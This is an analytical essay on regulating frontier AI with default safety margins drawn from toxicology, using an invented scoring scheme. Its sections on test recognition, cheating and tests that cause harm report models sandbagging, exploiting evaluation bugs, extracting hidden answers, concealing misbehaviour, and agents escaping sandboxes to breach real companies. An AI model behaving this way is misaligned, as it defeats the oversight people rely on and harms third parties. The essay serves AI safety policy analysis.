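*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal argument from the same fact. It cites Judge Weeramantry, who dissented when an international court declined to continue New Zealand's case against nuclear tests. He thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof when the party threatening irreversible damage holds most of the information about it. The article applies this to AI and concludes that nobody should authorise an AI product until its potential harms are "fully understood". The case for reversing the burden is persuasive, though a dissent is weak legal authority. But the proposed test is too strict. No developer fully understands its models, so none could meet it, and the default would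 amount to a ban.

AI developers, like chemical companies, gain from staying silent when the government has to prove danger before it can act. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 leaned toward putting that burden on the government. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI noted that the bill would restrict the government's power to block a dangerous model unless the model posed imminent catastrophic harm. An official with an ambiguous test result would be unable to block the model under that rule.

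On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something much stricter. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Bullock liked the proposal but predicted that Anthropic would keep lobbying against strong laws. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that the company also wants mandatory national rules based on capability. Any rule of this kind needs a way to decide whether a model has passed a limit when the tests are uncertain, and a default margin is one way to do that.

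Some critics think tests are too immature to be relied on in this way. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that premature regulation could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, and preferred rough commitments that companies try out and keep revising. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, whose essay Common Dreams also reports, draw the opposite conclusion from much the same weakness. They argue that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so approving models case by case would let companies continue dangerously with official endorsement.

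A margin partly answers both objections, because a regulator can act on a poor measurement by allowing for its error, and can revise the allowance later. But multiplying a score doesn't make it more informative. If test scores contain almost no information about danger, Westover and Sheffield are right and the regulator needs a different kind of rule.

### A worked scheme

The following scheme is invented. A law requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter security and filters on dangerous requests, for any model that could complete 30% of a set of hazardous tasks in real use. A developer's model completes 12% of them in the developer's own test. The law multiplies that score by a default factor of 4, made up of 2 for capability the test missed and 2 for the step from the test to real use:

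$$12\% \times 2 \times 2 = 48\%$$

The model therefore needs the safeguards. The developer can accept this or pay for more evidence.

| Evidence | Success in tests | Missed capability | Transfer to real use | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | 12% | 2 | 2 | 48% |
| Independent testers find almost nothing more | 12% | 1.2 | 2 | 28.8% |
| Independent testers find much more | 20% | 1 | 2 | 40% |

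In the second row, independent testers try hard to improve on the developer's result and fail, which justifies a factor of 1.2. The estimate drops below 30%, so the developer may release the model without the extra safeguards. In the third row, the testers use better prompts and tools, and the model completes 20% of the tasks. Even if their work is thorough enough to lower the first factor to 1, the model still needs the safeguards. If they had raised the score above 24%, the estimate would have been higher than the default's 48%. The developer takes the same kind of gamble as a chemical company that pays for a study of rats and volunteers.

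The 28.8% in the second row is uncomfortably close to the limit. If the test had only 50 tasks, that figure means the model completed six, and completing a seventh would have raised the estimate to 33.6%. A regulator could instead start from the cautious end of the confidence interval, as toxicologists do with a benchmark dose. For six tasks out of 50, the upper end is about 24%, so the developer would have a strong reason to run a larger test.

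Multiplying percentages can also produce impossible estimates at high scores, since a model that completed 30% of the tasks would get an estimate of 120%. Multiplying the odds instead avoids this. The three estimates become 35%, 25% and 33%, and the decisions stay the same.

Whether the developer pays for testing depends on what the safeguards cost. Filters it has already built cost little to reuse, but stricter controls during development are more expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new security standards required substantial engineering work and caused significant delays. OpenAI's monitoring also added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. For a developer that spends $500 million a year running such models, a 20% increase would cost $100 million. A $5 million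 independent test would be worth buying, on average, if it had more than a 5% chance of removing the monitoring requirement.

### What could justify each number

The first factor covers capability the test missed. A weak test can miss a lot, because a model often does better with different instructions, more attempts or extra software. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes evidence a developer could offer about a model's hacking ability. The developer would document how it tried to draw out the model's best performance, and independent reviewers would read the report along with transcripts of individual runs. The developer could also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the task. If fine-tuning barely raises the score, the original test probably missed little.

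Developers' current policies often don go this far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point. The developer's policy listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but it gave no empirical reason to think these were enough and didn't compare them with what an attacker might try. Under the invented scheme, that developer would keep the full factor of 2.

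The record of earlier models would be better evidence. Suppose independent teams had retested ten of a developer's models a year after release, using the best tools available by then, and raised the scores by between 2% and 20%. A factor of 1.2 would have covered all ten, but it might be too small for the eleventh, because somebody may invent a new way of using models after its release. *Safety Cases* (2024) makes this point about GPT-2, an old and weak model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It is still difficult to rule out that later additions will make AI systems dangerous, so a developer needs a large margin to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities.

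The second factor covers the difference between a test and real use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes trials that measure how well people carry out a difficult or dangerous task with a model's help. Suppose the model completes 12% of the tasks alone, and volunteers working with it complete 18%. The developer could then argue for a factor of 1.5 instead of 2. Multiplying 12% by 1.5, and by 1.2 for missed capability, the estimate would fall to 21.6%.

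The factor could also be below 1. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes malicious code that most basic security software would catch. The model would do well in a test without such software but probably do little damage to a well-monitored network. But no ethical trial can let volunteers build a real weapon, so researchers have to use harmless stand-ins. Part of the factor for real use may therefore be impossible to replace with evidence, like the toxicologists' factor for differences in tissue sensitivity among people.

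No body of past cases yet supports the 2 and 2, or shows that 1.2 is a safe replacement. Dourson and Stara could compare 52 pairs of short and long animal studies when they examined a tenfold factor. Nobody has a similar series that compares AI test scores with what the same models later did in the world. The 30% limit is also a guess. Google DeepMind notes that a phrase such as "meaningfully increases" an amateur's ability to cause severe harm needs a precise definition before anyone can measure it.

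The food-additive factor of 100 also began as an arbitrary choice, and a regulator can defend starting with a guess if she has a plan to replace it. She could require developers to retest every large model a year after release and publish both scores. After about 30 models, she could set the first factor high enough to have covered nearly all of them. The second factor would take longer to set, because serious harm is rare and attackers don't publish their success rates.

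### Models that recognise or cheat the test

An AI model may recognise a safety test, a problem that toxicity studies on rats don't have. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reported that models sometimes realised they were being tested, and that this made them less likely to break rules covertly. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

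The invented scheme measures ability, so the equivalent worry is sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose. *Safety case template for frontier AI* treated this as hypothetical in 2024 and recommended fine-tuning as a check. A model could resist the fine-tuning only if its abilities had jumped suddenly, and results from earlier models in the same family give some indication of whether they have. The check seems reasonable for now, though it gets weaker as models improve faster.

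METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of the test environment, cheated and tried to conceal misbehaviour. It found the cheating and concealment partly reassuring, because a developer that catches these would probably also catch something worse. It said it might worry *more* if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to evade detection. A regulator therefore shouldn't shrink a margin just because a test found no problems. The regulator could keep the first factor at 2 for any model that often recognises tests, unless fine-tuning or another method confirms the score. OpenAI's guidelines from September 2026 similarly suggested that developers track whether models recognise tests during training and set levels at which to stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

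Cheating caused a more immediate problem for METR when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the test, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
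|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. A default factor of 4 looks small by comparison.

The same choice could decide the outcome of the invented scheme. Suppose the test has 100 tasks and the model solves 12 honestly, cheats on 10 and fails the rest. Multiplying the score by factors of 1.2 and 2 gives an estimate of 28.8% if cheating counts as failure, 32% if the testers drop those tasks, and 52.8% if it counts as success. A developer that could choose the method after seeing the results would count cheating as failure, because that gives the lowest estimate.

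The regulator should set the scoring rule before the test. For hazardous tasks, she could count cheating as success unless the developer shows that the trick would not work outside the test. This is cautious but not absurd, particularly for hacking, where much of the skill is finding bugs that the examiners missed. A failed measurement also needn't prevent a judgement. METR still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, though OpenAI had supplied those scores, so the conclusion rested partly on the developer's own evidence.

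### Tests that cause harm

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own using software tools) attacked a real company's systems while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that they escaped the test environment through a previously unknown bug and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency reported the same month that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. A list of criticisms reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the misconfiguration explained these incidents better than misaligned goals did. Anthropic later retracted the letter.

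A serious objection is that a margin that rewards testing would lead to more tests, some of which could go wrong in this way. But developers can test smaller models and shorter runs before larger ones, just as toxicologists give volunteers only a tiny dose. OpenAI did this in August, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold and ran smaller ones to see how the model behaved.

A regulator could also refuse to count any evidence from a test that ran outside an approved environment. Developers would then have to make a test safe before they could use its results to reduce their margins. Approval would need outside checks, because OpenAI's own precautions had gaps. After another model briefly gained internet access in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October with no internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training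 with enhanced security, no internet access* that three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

One advantage of a default margin over a legal duty to test is that a developer that thinks a test is too dangerous can skip it and install the safeguards instead.

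### Small developers, foreign rivals and new models

A $2 million test costs 0.4% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million and 40% for one that brings in $5 million. Lawmakers usually address this difference by exempting small companies. Anthropic's proposed framework from June 2026 would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would go further by aiming the law at large developers instead of particular models, partly because thresholds based on a model's characteristics can quickly become outdated.

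It is probably right to start with the largest developers, since they have built the most capable models. But a small company may later be able to build a dangerous model cheaply, and Anthropic expects the computing power required to fall. A margin can be easier on small companies than a compulsory test, because they can accept the default safeguards without paying for a study. A regulator could also let them rely on tests of a more capable model, if there were a sound way to compare it with theirs.

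Foreign competition is harder to deal with. President Trump has argued for milder rules by citing the risk that China will catch up. Amodei replies that tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment would preserve the American lead and give companies room to be careful. Countries could also try to agree on limits, but The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that these would be hard to verify. The test-ban treaty of 1963 covered nuclear explosions that other countries could detect from a distance and left out underground ones that they couldn't. A data centre training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

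The strength of this objection depends on what the margin triggers. If a high estimate means better filters and security, the developer loses some money and little time, and a country could require the same of foreign companies that sell there. The EU already does this with imported chemicals. If a high estimate means that training has to stop, a rival abroad could take the lead, and the objection is much stronger. The invented scheme avoids the strongest form of the objection by requiring safeguards, but it would also do less to slow a dangerous race.

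Evidence about a model can also become outdated soon after a developer has paid for it. A study of a food additive may be useful for decades, while an AI company may replace its model within months. METR has sometimes dealt with this by applying earlier findings to a new model. It had concluded that incremental development of models like OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain risks, including that a model would spread by itself. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked that the new model had no changes critical to those risks and that its time horizon, about 2 hours 42 minutes, was in line with the trend. It then treated the model as a low-risk improvement. This saves work, but small improvements can add up, as they can under the EU code's relief for similar models.

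A regulator could keep evidence useful for longer by tying the first factor to a developer's testing *method*. If the method had underestimated the last five models by less than 20%, the sixth could start with a factor of 1.2, unless the developer had changed how it builds or tests models. The developer would then have a reason to maintain a good record, as a power station does to maintain its monitors.

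Developers would still have to test before a model became more capable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that nobody can run evaluations constantly, so developers leave a buffer, measured in computing power or months, between the point at which a test raises concern and real danger. Amodei's proposed waiting period could serve a similar purpose. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try 14 days first, and Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks even the longer period is too short. Neither period would leave much time for a slow trial with volunteers, so developers would probably keep the default factor for real use.

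A margin based on inability is also useful only for a limited time. *Safety Cases* predicts that AI systems able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would have some of the dangerous abilities that developers now test for. Once a model completes 40% of the hazardous tasks, even cutting the factors for missed capability and real use to 1 would not bring it under the limit. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards work, which requires different evidence and a different margin.

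### Who would judge the evidence

Somebody has to decide whether a developer's testing justifies lowering the margin to 1.2 or only to 1.6. At 1.6, the estimate would be 38.4% and the safeguards would stay. In 2026, companies and one American state proposed or adopted several ways of examining such evidence.

OpenAI's approach relies on safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case suits a margin that evidence can replace because the developer has to make the argument and can support each step with evidence. A reviewer could ask how the developer tried to improve the model's score, who repeated the work, and why volunteers' results should hold for real attackers.

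In its September guidelines on one stage of training, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases, was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and was holding a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. The requirements therefore have a practical effect, but OpenAI's own staff and a committee of its foundation's board review the decisions, so the company still decides whether its evidence is strong enough to displace its own default.

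Embedded evaluators could reduce that problem. These are outsiders who work inside a company, with access like an employee's, to check whether it does what it claims. Anthropic gave six METR employees such access in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware and office space, though customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to publicly. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

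This is a clear improvement on METR's position when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information, though METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions. An embedded evaluator is well placed to judge the first factor, because she can see whether the company tried as hard to draw out a model's hazardous abilities as its profitable ones.

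The weakness is that developers choose their evaluators, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back may be lenient. Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, compares them unfavourably with the teams of examiners that work inside large banks. Even those banks' supervisors missed the low default estimates in Germany. It would be better for a regulator to assign the evaluators and charge the developer for them. Their findings would also need some legal effect, because an embedded evaluator who thinks the right factor is 1.6 can currently publish that view but can't make the company use that factor.

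Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The audits start on 1 January 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. WSGR Data Advisor explains that the developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of its published documents, and that the auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's requirements on safety frameworks.

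The framework is the developer's own published policy. The audit described in DLA Piper (2026) checks compliance with the section of the law about these frameworks, which is much narrower than checking whether the model is safe. If a company's policy allows for 5 points of error on a test, an auditor can find that the company applied that margin correctly even if the true error is closer to 20. The audits should still catch a company that ignores its own rules. They would do more if the state set a default margin and required every framework to include it, because the auditor could then check each reduction in the margin against the evidence.

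In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi worries that a determined company could game any risk report the law requires. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another for its own use. A default margin discourages vague reports, because the developer has to show something specific to reduce it. But it also gives developers more reason to mislead, so the regulator would need outside testers as well as documents.

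### Compared with other rules

The table applies four kinds of rule to the model that completes 12% of the hazardous tasks.

| Rule | What happens to the model | Developer's reason to test further |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable margin | Needs safeguards until evidence lowers the estimate below 30% | Strong if the safeguards are expensive |
| Fixed limit at a score of 7.5% | Needs safeguards whatever later evidence shows about the factors | Almost none |
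| Compulsory test | Depends on how the regulator reads the 12% | Only as far as the order requires |
| Liability | No safeguards required | Depends on whether victims could prove their case |

The fixed limit of 7.5% in the table applies the default factor of 4 permanently, since 7.5% times 4 is 30%. The regulator doesn't have to judge disputed evidence, and developers can't loosen the limit with a biased study. If AI tests proved as easy to manipulate as the German banks' risk models, that would be a good reason to prefer a fixed limit. However, some harmless models would carry safeguards they don't need. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed going further, with a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. A ban may be easier to defend than a margin when the harm would be irreversible, because the regulator couldn't learn from a mistake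 and raise the factor afterwards.

A compulsory test gets results from the developers with the most reason to avoid testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed one in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to submit them to the Department of Energy before selling them, or face steep daily fines. Amodei would let either government agencies or licensed third parties do the testing. But a test only gives the regulator a score of 12%, and taking that score at face value would mean assuming both factors are 1. As with chemicals, she can combine the two rules by ordering a basic test and then applying the default factors to the score.

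Liability does not require a score or threshold set in advance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that the law also needs ways to respond after harm occurs, because AI systems keep learning and behave differently in different settings, which limits how well anyone can predict their risks. It describes reforms under which courts would presume an AI system defective unless the developer proved otherwise. This presumption resembles Wagner's proposal for untested chemicals and would give developers a reason to test their systems before anyone sued.

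The threat of liability is weakest for the largest disasters. A company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion gives it no more reason to be careful than one that costs $50 billion. Victims of a cyberattack may also never learn which model the attacker used. Amodei wants liability to continue alongside regulation, even for companies that follow every rule. That would discourage a developer from using a weak study to win a smaller margin, because a court could still hold the developer responsible for the harm. But it would also bring back the problem Wagner found with chemicals. A bad test result can help future plaintiffs, which is another reason to make basic tests compulsory.
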